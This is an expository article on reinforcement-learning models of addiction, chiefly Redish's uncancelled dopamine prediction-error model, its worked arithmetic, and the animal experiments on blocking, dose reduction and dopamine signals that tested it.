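# Computational Reinforcement-Learning Models of Addiction

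## Addiction and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Computational reinforcement-learning models of addiction are mathematical accounts of how drug use comes to dominate a person's or animal's behaviour. Their equations come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can use rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same equations to describe ordinary learning in the brain, and addiction researchers try to find which part of that learning a drug could disturb.

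### What addiction is

*Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) defines drug addiction as a chronic relapsing disorder with compulsive intake, loss of control over intake, and damage to social and working life. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, uses the term "substance use disorder". *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* lists its eleven criteria, including taking more than intended, failing to cut down, craving, giving up other activities, continuing despite physical or psychological harm, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal. The disorder is mild if a person meets two or three criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. Two people with a moderate disorder may therefore share no criteria, so a model that fits one of them need not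 fit the other.

*Controversies in Assessment, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Kratom Use Disorder* points out that none of the criteria directly measures how often someone takes the drug. Addiction means that use persists although it does more harm than good, so a person can drink every evening without being addicted to alcohol. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) makes the same distinction between use and addiction for laboratory animals: most of those that take a drug cut back when its drawbacks increase, and only a small proportion do not.

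The models mainly try to account for four kinds of behaviour: escalation, use despite harm, craving and relapse. In escalation, intake grows over weeks or months. Craving is an intense urge to use the drug, which *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* distinguishes from ordinary desire because it is involuntary and unwanted. Relapse is a return to use after a period without it. Redish notes that people can crave without relapsing and relapse without craving, so a model that produces one does not necessarily explain the other.

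Persisting despite harm is not enough to define addiction. Economists call demand inelastic when buyers hardly cut back as the price rises. Demand for drugs is inelastic over part of its range, but so is demand for oxygen. Redish also mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing after Stalin had sent him to the gulag, but his persistence is not considered an addiction. Redish borrows a test from Jerome Wakefield, who defines a psychiatric disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some system fails to work as it should and society judges the result bad enough to change. Learning models can address only the dysfunction, not society's judgment of it.

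### How laboratories measure it

Most of the animal evidence comes from self-administration experiments, in which an animal, usually a rat, presses a lever to receive a dose of a drug. The number of doses taken measures drug use. Experimenters then add conditions meant to bring out something closer to addiction.

In a progressive-ratio test, each dose requires more lever presses than the one before. *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* used the steps 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20 and so on, and recorded the breakpoint, the last step a rat completed before going an hour without completing another. The breakpoint is used as a measure of how hard the animal will work for the drug.

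Short and long access differ in the length of the daily session. In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), one group of rats could take cocaine for one hour a day and another for six. Animals with long access tend to escalate their intake, and those that do also press more on a progressive-ratio schedule, according to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*.

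Punishment tests measure whether an animal keeps taking a drug when doing so also brings something unpleasant. In the large cocaine study, a half-second footshock accompanied 30% of the infusions during a one-hour session, and the researchers compared intake with that of the previous day, without shocks. The literature calls drug seeking or taking compulsive when it continues despite punishment or other seriously harmful consequences.

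Choice tests offer a rat two levers, one for the drug and one for another reward. Rats will press more for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin when each is offered alone, yet Serge Ahmed's laboratory found, in work that Redish describes, that the same rats reliably take the saccharin when they can have either. The large cocaine study found that escalation, resistance to shock and breakpoint are closely correlated across rats, and treats them as measures of one underlying trait. This correlation does not explain the discrepancy, because it shows which rats are more drawn to cocaine than others, while a choice test measures which reward a single rat prefers. Redish's explanation is that working for a drug and choosing between two rewards use different decision systems, each of which assigns its own value to cocaine.

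### States, rewards and values

A reinforcement-learning model describes behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in a state, which is its situation as the model represents it, such as a light being on or a lever being within reach. It may take an action, such as pressing the lever, and it then receives a reward r, a number for how good the immediate outcome is. The number can be zero, or negative for a punishment. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, stress that a thing's reward value can change, since what food or drink is worth to an animal depends on its internal state and past experience.

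A learner guided only by immediate reward would never cross a room to reach a lever. To do so, it must estimate the value of a state, V, which is the total future reward it can expect from that state, with delayed reward counted for less.

V(current) = the expected sum of r(now) + γ r(one step later) + γ² r(two steps later) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast rewards lose value with delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away adds 0.81 to the value of the current state.

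Taken literally, the definition would oblige the learner to wait for every later reward before it could correct an estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s, avoids the wait. Everything in the sum after the first term is just γ times the value of the next state. If the estimates are right, then, V(current) should on average equal r + γV(next). While they are still wrong the two sides differ, and the difference is the prediction error:

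δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

The learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of this error:

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. When α is high, the learner's estimates change quickly, and a single odd result can easily shift them.

Redish explains the sign of δ with the example of a soda machine. If the machine gives two cans for the price of one, the error is positive, and the buyer becomes more willing to use the machine. If it gives no can, the error is negative. If it gives one can, as expected, the error is zero and the buyer learns nothing, even though the drink tastes as good as ever, because the error measures surprise about value rather than pleasure.

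The same δ can train actions. In *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, Keiflin and Janak (2015) give a rule in which the δ that follows an action raises or lowers the learner's tendency to repeat that action in the same state.

### A worked example

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives one step later. The trial ends with the juice, so V(next) is 0. Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9, and the light's initial value be 0. On the first trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75.

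There is also an error when the light comes on. Until then, the animal is waiting and cannot tell when the next light will appear. To keep the arithmetic simple, the value of waiting stays at 0 throughout, so the error at the light is 0.9 times the light's current value.

| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
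| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.063 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.031 | 0.984 |

By the sixth trial, the juice produces almost no error, and nearly all the error now occurs at the light, which produced none at first. If a tone regularly came one step before the light, the error would move back again, to the tone. An event or action some steps before a reward can gain value from it in this way. If the juice failed to arrive on the seventh trial, the error at that moment would be 0 − 0.984 = −0.984, meaning the outcome was much worse than predicted.

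The example also accounts for blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome. If a bell rings with the light from the seventh trial on, δ stays close to zero because the light already predicts the juice, so the bell gains almost no value however often it rings.

### Dopamine as the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release over wide areas of the brain, and addictive drugs raise its level, directly or indirectly. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one experiment a monkey reached into a covered box for a piece of apple. Over 80% of the neurons fired when its fingers touched the food, but they did not fire for the reach or when it touched a wire without food. When the box's door reliably opened before the reach, however, 77% of the neurons fired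 at the door's opening and did not respond to the food. In later experiments, a light came to predict fruit juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below its resting level at the moment the juice was due.

In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that the rise and fall of dopamine firing around its resting rate represents the prediction error δ, which the neurons broadcast to the regions that form the predictions. δ closely matches the pattern in the table: a burst at the unexpected juice, then a burst at the light and none at the juice, then a dip when the juice is missing. A signal for reward itself would not follow this pattern. The 1996 version of the equation leaves out discounting, which Schultz and colleagues added a year later.

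Other laboratories have since also found the shift from reward to cue in rats and mice. But recordings alone cannot show that the animal learns from the signal. Keiflin and Janak cite a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that tested this using blocking. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar, and then a visual cue was added to the sound. Normally the rats would have learned little about the visual cue. They did learn about it when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, but not when the stimulation came between trials. A well-timed pulse of dopamine can therefore substitute for a missing prediction error, though this does not show that the brain computes δ by the TD equation.

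Neuroscientists still dispute the proposal. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the field either to improve the TD account considerably or to give it up. Dopamine neurons are not all alike, and even in the original monkey recordings only 55 to 80% of them showed the pattern. They also fire slowly at rest, and Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, doubt that a pause in firing can convey how bad an outcome was. This matters because continued use despite punishment is a hallmark of addiction. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, use eleven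 tests in mice to argue for a rival theory, in which dopamine carries information about what causes reward. However, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports mouse data that conflict with their model and fit a suitably built TD model.

The dispute affects some models of addiction more than others. Some depend on dopamine being δ, or something very close to it. Others use TD learning only to describe behaviour and could still hold under a different account of dopamine.

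### Stored values and planning

The learner in the worked example stores a value for the light but has no representation of juice. Model-free control chooses actions using such stored values, without representing what the actions lead to. Model-based control uses a learned model of the world to predict an action's consequences and evaluates them anew each time.

A person who stops at the same bakery every morning might hear one evening that it will be closed the next day. Under model-free control, she still turns into the bakery's street, because hearing the news does not change that turn's high stored value. She gets a negative δ only when she finds the door locked, and it may take several such mornings to lower the value. Under model-based control, she uses the news to predict that the turn leads to a locked door, and walks on. This kind of planning is flexible but slower than using stored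 values, which are out of date whenever the world has changed since the last visit.

Model-free control resembles what psychologists call habit, a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The two are not identical, because model-free control is a way of computing a choice, while habit is a pattern in behaviour. Redish finds the label "model-free" unfortunate because the learner needs some knowledge of the world to recognise which situation it is in before it can look up a value.

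Some researchers hold that craving requires a model-based process, because a craving is always for something and so involves expecting the drug. This view makes relapse without craving easier to understand, since a stored value can trigger drug seeking without any thought of the drug.

### Where a fault can sit

Redish and colleagues argued in 2008 that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, each a different failure in decision-making. Most of these failures correspond to a part of the learner described above. A drug that raises dopamine may add an error to δ that learning cannot cancel. The fault may also lie in r, because the value of a dose depends partly on the body's needs, which repeated use can change. Cues that predict the drug may motivate the learner more than the predicted reward warrants. The discount factor may be too low, so that illness next year counts for little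 when the learner decides whether to take a dose tonight. Control may shift too readily from planning to stored values, or planning may continue but rely on false beliefs, as when a teenager smokes because he thinks it will make him attractive. Finally, the learner may misjudge which state it is in, and treat a place where the drug is no longer available as a new situation, leaving the old values unchanged.

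## A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In the example with the light and the juice, learning stopped when the light's value matched the juice's and δ fell to zero. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what would happen if a drug kept δ above zero however well the animal predicted it. He hypothesized that dopamine carries the TD prediction error and that cocaine chemically produces a surge of dopamine, whatever the animal expects. Every dose would then have the same effect on learning as a pleasant surprise.

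Cocaine blocks dopamine reuptake, so more dopamine stays in the gaps between neurons. Nicotine and heroin raise dopamine indirectly, and Redish expects them to affect learning in the same way. He does not claim that drugs have no other effects, or that this is the only reason they are addictive.

### The equation

Redish writes the ordinary error in a form that allows for steps of different lengths:

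δ = γ^d [R + V(next)] − V(current)

For a step that delivers a drug, he replaces this with

δ = max{γ^d [R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D}

V(current), V(next) and γ have the same meaning as before. R is the reward the agent receives on entering the next state, and d is the time it spent in the current one, so γ^d shrinks as the wait grows. γ^d multiplies both R and V(next) because the reward comes at the end of the wait. D is the size of the dopamine surge that the drug causes. max{ , } takes the larger of its two quantities, so δ can never be less than D, which is the floor. The rest of the learning rule is unchanged.

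Read literally, Redish's equation does not reduce to the ordinary one when D is zero, although he writes that it does. The floor would be zero, which would remove every negative error, including the one that occurs when an expected drop of juice does not arrive. The model makes sense only if the floor applies solely to steps that deliver a drug.

A drug therefore has two separate effects. R is a reward of normal size, which the learner can come to predict like any other, and it explains why people first take the drug. D is small and, in Redish's account, slowly turns early use into compulsive use, without requiring any change in the brain's sensitivity to dopamine. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, interpret R as the euphoria that cocaine produces. They defend using two terms for one drug on the grounds that this euphoria depends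 partly on the dopamine surge but also on other effects of the drug.

### Three ways of adding the drug

In his simulated choice task Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting, and a trial that ends with the drug, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. It also allows a comparison with two simpler ways of putting the same surge into the learner:

- D as part of the reward: δ = (1 + 0.025) − V
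- D added to the error, without a floor: δ = 1 − V + 0.025
- D added to the error, with Redish's floor: δ = max{1 − V + 0.025, 0.025}

The table gives the value of the state that leads to the drug, starting from 0, with a natural reward of 1 for comparison.

| Receipts | Natural reward | D in the reward | D in the error, no floor | D in the error, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
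| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

Without discounting, adding D to the reward gives the same equation as adding it to the error. In both cases, the value rises past 1 and the ordinary part of the error, 1 − V, turns negative. Learning stops when the value reaches 1.025, because that part is then −0.025 and exactly cancels the surge. At that point the learner expects a slightly better reward than the drug's R alone.

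With the floor, the value follows the same path as without it for the first 36 doses. After that, the ordinary part of the error is negative, but the floor keeps δ at 0.025. Each further dose then raises the value by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025, without limit, so 400 more doses add as much value as the original reward had.

Learning cannot cancel the prediction error because the error has a floor, not because dopamine is added. Without the floor, negative errors could offset the added surge, and learning would easily compensate for it. Redish describes his step as adding a dopamine increase that learning cannot compensate for, which makes the addition itself sound like the cause.

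A later model by Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, supports this. It also adds a positive drug term to the error, but its learner has several levels, from abstract plans down to single movements. At each level, the drug's value settles D above its value at the next more abstract level, and the error falls to zero. That could not happen if the error had a floor at D. They say the hierarchy keeps the drug's value from growing endlessly, but the single-level arithmetic above also does this without a floor.

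Dezfouli and colleagues argue that the floor exists in the brain, citing recordings in which brief dopamine surges tracked the brain's cocaine concentration and were unrelated to the rats' responses or to cues. These recordings are good evidence for a surge that does not depend on expectation. But the floor also requires that a dip in dopamine cannot be subtracted from that surge, and the recordings do not show this.

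A better argument might start from Redish's remark, made in another context, that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. But the drug's value would grow endlessly only if the dip in firing after a missing reward had no effect at all. If negative errors counted for just a tenth of their full size, the value in this example would still settle, at 1.25.

### What the simulations produced

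Redish ran the model on three kinds of simulated task, this time with delays and discounting. He did not fit it to data from animals or people, so the results indicate the direction of each effect but are a poor guide to its size.

In the choice task, one path led to the drug and another to an ordinary reward, whose size Redish varied between 0 and 3. The agent chose each path with a probability proportional to its value. Redish compared the agent's choices between its 250th and 500th actions with those between its 750th and 1,000th. The agent chose the drug less often when the competing reward was larger, but with more experience it chose the drug more often against a competing reward of the same size. An ordinary reward would not show this increase, because its value stops growing.

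The change is slow. By hand calculation, an agent offered a competing reward of 2 would choose the drug about 37% of the time after 100 doses and 63% after 1,000. The drug's value overtakes the competitor's after about 435 doses. From then on, the agent mostly turns down a reward twice as large as the drug's own R, and Redish calls such behaviour irrational.

He compares this with experiments in which animals chose between cocaine and food, and people chose between cocaine and money. In both, subjects chose cocaine less often when the alternative was better. He also applies it to treatment programmes that offer patients vouchers for not using drugs. In his account, vouchers work because a large enough alternative can outweigh even a heavily inflated drug value, but they work only partly because that value has grown. They should help most early in the move from casual use to addiction.

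Redish next simulated sessions of a fixed simulated time in which each choice had a cost. He counted the choices made at costs from 0 to 0.5, as a share of the number made at zero cost. The share fell with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug, so an increase of 0.1 in cost removed about 15% of the original choices for the natural reward and about 8% for the drug. Cost therefore reduced drug choices, but less than it reduced choices of natural rewards, which matches the relative inelasticity that economists had reported for drugs.

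A drug's value grows with use, while the cost of obtaining it stays fixed. In the hand-worked example, a cost of 0.5 is half of a natural reward's value, however often the agent has received it. The same cost is about 43% of the drug's value after 100 doses and 15% after 1,000. Redish therefore expects demand for a drug to become less elastic with use, and demand for natural rewards not to change. The economic theory of rational addiction, by contrast, predicts similar elasticity for both.

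The last simulation followed δ over 300 receipts of the reward, in a task where a cue came first. With a natural reward, δ moved from the reward to the cue, as in the earlier table for the light and the juice. With the drug, δ appeared at the cue but also remained at the drug, giving a double dopamine signal. Redish could already point to a 2003 experiment in which Phillips and colleagues trained rats to associate a light and sound with cocaine and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. Dopamine rose sharply at the light and sound, and again at the cocaine.

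This result fits the model but does not show whether there is a floor. An ordinary learner halfway through training also has an error at both points. On the second trial of the juice example, δ was 0.45 at the light and 0.5 at the juice. Only a surge at the drug that persists after the value has stopped changing, or that accompanies a value that never stops changing, would distinguish Redish's version from the others.

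### Predictions that could fail

Redish wanted his theory judged by whether its predictions came true, not by how many features of addiction it covered. His boldest prediction was that cocaine and other addictive drugs would not show blocking. Blocking occurs because δ is zero once a cue predicts the reward, so the animal does not learn about a second cue. When a light predicts cocaine, δ is still D, so the animal should also learn about an added bell.

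The model predicts that the animal will learn about the bell, but how much is less clear, because Redish did not estimate D from data. With his illustrative settings, a D of 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bell gains 0.0025 at each pairing if the values of the two cues simply add together. After 20 pairings it would be worth 0.05, while the light would be worth more than 1. An experimenter could easily miss an effect that small. For a drug with a larger D, the bell would gain value faster.

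*Understanding Addiction as a Pathological State of Multiple Decision Making Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2012) describes another consequence, which the 2004 paper does not mention. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a large dose of cocaine and the dose then shrinks, an ordinary learning model produces a negative prediction error and the lever's value falls. In Redish's model the smaller dose still brings some D, and the floor keeps the error from turning negative, so the value goes on rising. If halving the dose halves both R and D, the value rises by 0.00125 at each receipt instead of 0.0025. Without the floor it would fall from 1.025 to about 0.51. This is a sharper test than blocking, because the value rises with the floor and falls without it.

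Redish reported in 2021 that later experiments had contradicted his model on dose reduction, supported it on blocking in only a minority of rats, and found the double dopamine signal in a more complicated form than he had expected.

The floor also stops immediate punishment from lowering the value of the lever. Suppose that the first dose comes with a shock worth −2. The total reward on that step is 1 − 2 = −1, and the ordinary error would be strongly negative. The floor replaces it with 0.025, so the animal values the lever slightly more than before. A shock just after the drug can lower the value of the state the animal enters with the drug, but the floor stops that loss from passing back to the lever. Keramati and Gutkin make this objection to Redish's model and to the one by Dezfouli and colleagues. They point out that in animal experiments drug seeking becomes insensitive to punishment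 only after long use, whereas these models make an immediate punishment ineffective from the start.

This problem does not arise when the penalty comes before the animal gets the drug, because that step brings no dopamine surge and so has no floor. The result that sensitivity to penalties gradually falls therefore applies only to penalties that come before the drug. It does not extend to harm that comes with or after the dose, as much of the harm in human addiction does.

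### The limits Redish admitted

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows without bound, because the brain adapts to repeated cocaine in ways that should limit its effects. He proposed multiplying every R and D by a factor that represents dopamine's remaining effectiveness and shrinks with each dose, and he used 0.99^n, where n is the number of doses so far. In simulation, this kept the values finite, and the model's behaviour was otherwise similar.

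Because the factor applies to all rewards, the repair also lowers the value of natural ones. With the settings of the hand-worked example, the drug's value now levels off at about 1, but a natural reward that was once worth 1 is worth only 0.37 after 100 doses and less than 0.01 after 500. The learner still prefers the drug, but it does so because the other rewards have lost their value. It is plausible that heavy drug use causes some loss of interest in other rewards, but a fall of 99% is hard to believe. A slower decline in the factor would make the loss less severe. Dezfouli and colleagues object that the factor has no clear function in decision-making. Their own model instead limits the drug's value with a rising baseline against which the learner measures all rewards.

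Extinction, the decline of a response when its reward stops coming, is a more serious difficulty. If the drug no longer arrives, there is no surge and no floor, and the ordinary equation applies again. The value of 3.412 that took 1,000 doses to build then falls by a tenth with each unrewarded press, and is below 1 after twelve. The model is meant to explain why addiction lasts, but it predicts that the learned value will fade almost at once. Redish acknowledged that simple decay describes extinction poorly even for natural rewards, because an extinguished response can quickly return. He suggested that the learner might need to add new states to its representation of the world. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), which he wrote with colleagues, develops that idea and argues that extinction must involve something other than unlearning.

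He also listed what the model leaves out: tolerance, sensitization (a growing response to the same dose), withdrawal and the relief that a new dose brings, the way users adjust their intake to keep a steady level of drug in the body, and the large differences between individuals. He thought some of these would be easy to add. For instance, sensitization would follow if D increased with experience. Individual differences could presumably be represented as differences in D, but the model does not explain why D would be larger in one animal than in another.

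*Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, notes that the model gives only drugs the power to create addiction, because only they stimulate dopamine from outside the learning process. Gambling has no D, yet people become addicted to it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers a possible explanation. Its learner predicts reward from a simplified, inflexible representation of the states it expects to visit, and the mismatch this creates is enough to keep producing a positive error at the reward. If that model is right, an error can persist without a drug acting directly on dopamine, so finding a persistent error in a drug user would not by itself show that the drug's chemistry caused it.

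Redish's model also contains only one learning system, which stores values and does not plan. He did not restrict its "actions" to simple movements, since people with addictions find drugs in very flexible ways, but the equations do not explain that flexibility. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups the model with accounts that treat addiction as a fault of the habit system, and argues that growing evidence points to several learning systems. Redish had already allowed for this in the closing lines of his 2004 paper, which suggest that addiction probably arises from transitions between learning algorithms.

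## Experiments that tested the uncancelled prediction error

Most experiments on Redish's model have found evidence against it, but they test different parts of it. Some test whether a drug causes dopamine release that expectation does not cancel. Others test the model's assumption that the prediction error δ never falls below the drug's dopamine surge D.

### Blocking

A blocking experiment needs control animals that are trained with the new cue without having already learned about the old one. If they learn more about the new cue than animals that already knew the old one, the old cue has blocked learning about the new one.

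In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested for blocking in rats that gave themselves cocaine, the drug whose effects Redish had used to build his model. They measured how well each cue could later revive drug seeking, and they found blocking, which Redish had predicted would not occur.

How strongly this counts against the model depends on the size of D. Suppose a rat has 150 pairings of the drug with the first cue and then 60 with both cues together. With the settings of the earlier worked example, the new cue ends up with a value of 0.15, compared with 1.06 in a control animal. An experimenter would call that difference blocking, so the small D in Redish's simulations does not support his prediction.

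Blocking nearly disappears if the surge D is as large as the reward, since the new cue then has a value of 6.0 in rats already trained on the first cue and 6.3 in controls. But with a surge that large, the drug's value would overtake a competing reward of 2 after about 17 doses, compared with about 435 under Redish's settings. That is hard to reconcile with the slow change from casual to compulsive use that the model is meant to explain. The revised model by Dezfouli and colleagues, which has a rising baseline, avoids this problem because it predicts blocking for cocaine.

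Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine leaves more dopamine between neurons but also makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine increases their short bursts of firing, which are thought to carry the prediction error, so it might disrupt blocking even though cocaine does not.

The researchers gave 134 male rats either food pellets or nicotine infusions. Over ten daily sessions, a light or a tone came on 15 times a day, paired with the reward for some rats and separate from it for the controls. In four further sessions, a second cue came with the reward for every rat. Finally, the rats could press one lever that only switched on a cue or another that did nothing. The share of presses on the working lever measured how rewarding the cue had become, and 0.5 meant no preference.

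| Group | Rats | Share of presses for the first cue | Share of presses for the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first cue paired with reward | 32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Food, control | 26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine, first cue paired with reward | 29 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Nicotine, control | 34 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The food rats showed blocking, with 0.59 for the second cue against 0.69 in the controls. The nicotine rats did not, but neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance. If the nicotine controls learned little about that cue, there was little learning for the first cue to block. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine rats was also not significant (p = 0.08).

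The best evidence for Redish therefore comes from seven rats, the quarter of the 29 that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. Their share fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, but the drop was not significant. In the eight corresponding food rats, the share fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that nicotine had prevented blocking in the high responders.

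These seven rats seem to have learned about the second cue, since the lowest quarter scored only 0.50 for it. But a non-significant drop in seven animals is weak evidence that there was no drop. The comparison is also not a proper test of blocking, because it lacks a control group of high responders that had not learned the first cue. Without such controls, even the food result is doubtful. The eight food rats scored 0.66 for the second cue, close to the food controls' 0.69, so by the usual standard they hardly showed blocking either.

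In 2021, Redish described this experiment as a success for his model, writing that most rats showed normal blocking for nicotine and that the high responders showed blocking for food but not for nicotine. The original report supports neither statement. The nicotine rats as a whole showed no blocking, and no rat received both rewards, so nobody could have compared the same animals on food and nicotine.

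### A smaller dose than expected

Reducing the dose tests the floor more directly, because the size of D hardly matters. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats to press two levers that gave the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and lowered the dose on the other. In Redish's model, the removed lever keeps its value, while the remaining lever gains value with every reduced dose. The rats instead pressed less for the smaller dose, which suggests that a smaller-than-expected dose of cocaine can produce a negative prediction error.

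The result counts against only the version of the model that puts a floor on δ. If the drug added D to δ without a floor, the lever's value would fall in the model too. But the endless growth in the drug's value depends on that floor.

### Dopamine at the cue and at the drug

The model did better with its prediction of two dopamine signals, one at the cue and one at the cocaine. Redish had cited a 2003 experiment by Phillips and colleagues in support of this prediction. They used fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, which measures dopamine several times a second and so can separate the two signals.

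Aragona and colleagues (2009) later found that the two signals occur in different parts of the accumbens. According to Redish's description of their results, the rise at the cue appears in the core, the inner part, and the rise at the drug appears in the shell around it.

Finding separate dopamine signals in the core and shell complicates Redish's model, in which a single δ carries both signals and trains every value. If the core learns the value of cues from its own dopamine, a surge confined to the shell may not inflate that value. The model could still work if the shell's signal reaches the values that guide drug seeking, but the existence of two signals does not establish this.

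Using microdialysis, which collects fluid from the brain over minutes, researchers also found that dopamine fell in rats when expected cocaine did not arrive. This shows that the brain can register a missing drug as worse than expected, but it does not test the floor on the prediction error, which applies only when the drug arrives.

### Recording the response to drug cues

If repeated doses keep raising the value of a drug cue, dopamine neurons should come to respond to it more strongly than to a cue for a natural reward. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording the same neurons' responses to both kinds of cue. The experiment used remifentanil, an opioid that clears from the blood within minutes, so the rats could receive many separate doses in one session.

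In the first experiment, seven rats learned the meaning of three five-second tones. One tone ended with a drop of sugar water, one began at the same time as an infusion of remifentanil, and one had no consequence. Four other rats heard only the sugar and neutral tones and never received the drug.

Over the first half second, 21 dopamine neurons in the drug-exposed rats responded about equally to the drug tone and the sugar tone, and more to both than to the neutral tone. Six rats that went on to a progressive-ratio test worked harder for remifentanil than for sugar, so the drug was not simply the less attractive reward.

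The effect of drug exposure was not specific to the drug tone. Neurons in the exposed rats fired faster at rest than neurons in rats that had never had the drug, and they responded more strongly to the sugar tone, the neutral tone and the sugar itself. Their firing also dipped normally when expected sugar did not arrive, so exposure had not abolished negative errors for natural rewards. The recordings showed no dip when expected remifentanil did not arrive, but the drug's effect on firing is so slow and spread out that a dip would be hard to see.

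The first experiment tests Redish's equation only loosely. The two rewards differed in size and timing, and the drug began to affect firing only about ten seconds after the infusion. The difference the model predicts could also be small. With Redish's illustrative settings, the value of a drug cue would be only 16% higher than that of a natural one after 100 doses if the two rewards were otherwise equal. A difference that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 21 neurons.

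The second experiment made the comparison fairer by giving water in both cases. A rat pressed a lever and heard one of three sounds. The first signalled water at the left-hand port, the second signalled the same amount of water at the right-hand port plus remifentanil, and the third signalled no reward. Five rats received the drug, and six received saline in its place.

The drug-exposed rats responded more accurately to the drug sound than to the water sound, and went to the correct port faster. They were also quicker to press the lever at the start of a trial, before they could know which reward was available. Exposure had therefore raised their general motivation as well as their reaction to the drug cue.

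The researchers recorded 31 dopamine neurons in these rats and 38 in the rats without drug experience. In both groups, the neurons responded slightly more to the sound paired with remifentanil or salt solution than to the water sound. Since both sounds meant only water to the rats without drug experience, this small difference probably had nothing to do with the drug. As in the first experiment, the exposed rats' neurons responded more strongly than the other rats' neurons to both sounds, the lever and the water.

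A light then confirmed that the rat had chosen the correct port. In the exposed rats, responses to the light before water and the light before water plus drug did not differ significantly, though the difference was close to significance (p = 0.057). The other rats showed no sign of a difference. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large selective effect than against a small one.

Equal responses would be hard to explain with ordinary TD learning as well as with Redish's floor, because a TD learner should value water plus a sought-after drug above water alone and respond more to the cue that predicts both. The rats may have learned not to expect the drug during recordings, which took place in a different chamber and without infusions. That is unlikely to fully explain equal responses, because the rats still reacted more strongly to the drug sound in those sessions.

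Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioid exposure makes dopamine neurons more excitable, which amplifies their responses to all the cues an animal meets where it takes the drug. This would help explain why rats often choose food over a drug, since responses to food cues are amplified too. It does not explain why the rats in the second experiment reacted more to the drug sound. Lehmann and colleagues think that planning systems elsewhere in the brain may direct the extra motivation toward the drug. Alternatively, local control of dopamine release in the forebrain may create a difference that is not visible in the neurons' firing.

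The two experiments used only 22 rats in all, 20 of them male. The researchers identified dopamine neurons by their firing pattern, not by a genetic marker. The same sound signalled the drug for every rat, so a difference between the sounds themselves could have hidden an effect or produced one. The researchers did not change dopamine firing to see whether behaviour followed, so the link between stronger responses and stronger motivation is only a correlation.

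### The reply that only some animals are vulnerable

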